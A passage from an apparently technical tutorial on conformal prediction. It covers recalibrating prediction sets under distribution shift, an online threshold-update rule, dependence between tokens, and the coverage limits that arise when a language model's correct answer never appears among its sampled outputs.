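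The ranking argument fails if the new input comes from a different distribution, because its score is no longer equally likely to have each rank. If the pictures become harder, scores rise and coverage falls below the target.

The simplest fix is to collect new labelled examples and use them to choose the threshold again. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this on ImageNet-V2 and restored coverage to 90% without retraining the networks. The sets for ResNet-152 grew from 10.4 to 27.2 labels with APS and from 2.1 to 5.7 with RAPS, because the new images were harder for the network.

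Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates cover this case with an extension that weights the held-out examples to resemble the new mix. If night pictures made up 20% of the held-out examples but make up 80% of new ones, each held-out night picture gets a weight of 4 and each day picture a weight of 1/4. But the user has to know or estimate these weights, and a wrong estimate can put coverage off target again.

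If the true labels arrive after each prediction, the user can adjust the threshold continuously and needs no assumption about the inputs. One simple rule raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it slightly after a success:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. For scores between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 gives a set with every label, so the threshold falls, and a threshold below 0 gives an empty set, so it rises. It therefore stays within a range of width $1 + \eta$. Adding up the steps over $n$ rounds shows that the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1 + \eta)/(\eta n)$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 1,000 rounds, that is 2.1 percentage points for any sequence of inputs.

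This guarantee concerns only the long-run average, so the rule could meet it with sets too large for months and too small afterwards. The online algorithms of Noarov and colleagues and of Fishelson and Mohri also allow for arbitrary changes, and they control more than a single average. But like this rule, they need the true label after every round, so none of these methods can be used with a wildlife camera whose pictures nobody checks.

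### Tokens in a text

Neighbouring tokens in a text are dependent because they share a topic, a style and an author. As a result, 1,000 tokens from ten documents contain much less information than 1,000 tokens each taken from a different document. A threshold set on the ten documents may suit them but fail on new ones.

Taking one token from each of 1,000 documents restores the ranking argument for a token drawn in the same way from a new document. Ulmer and colleagues instead look up held-out positions where the model's internal representation was similar to the one at the new position, and give those positions more weight. How well this works depends on how similar the retrieved positions are to the new one.

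Online methods allow any dependence between rounds. Fishelson and Mohri give next-token prediction as an example of their setting, although the number of rounds their method needs would be impractical for a language model's vocabulary. The threshold rule above is practical and works on existing text, where the true next token becomes known at once. When a model writes its own text, there is no true next token, so neither coverage nor the correction is defined token by token. One can still treat a prompt and its complete answer as a single example. If the prompts are exchangeable, the ranking argument then applies to whole answers, however strongly the tokens within them depend on each other.

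### Answers that never appear in the samples

The last difficulty is that nobody can list every possible whole answer. In practice, a program samples some answers from the model and builds the set from those, so no threshold can include an answer that was never sampled. If the model gives the right answer only 2% of the time, 20 samples miss it in 67% of cases and 50 samples miss it in 36%.

Conformal prediction reveals this limit if right answers that did not appear in the samples are given an infinite score. Suppose the right answer is missing for 150 of the 1,000 held-out questions. Only 850 scores are finite, so the 901st smallest, which is the threshold for a 90% target, is infinite, and the only valid prediction set includes every possible answer. The highest target with a finite threshold is 850/1,001, or about 85%. Leaving out the 150 questions would produce a finite threshold, but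 the guarantee would then apply only to questions whose right answer the model sampled.

The user can accept the lower target, draw more samples, or add an option that stands for every answer not listed, as Ren and colleagues did with their robot planner. With that option, the guarantee can hold at 90% again, because a set that includes it counts as correct when the right answer isn't listed. For those questions, the user knows to look elsewhere for the right answer, which is more useful than getting a short list of wrong ones.
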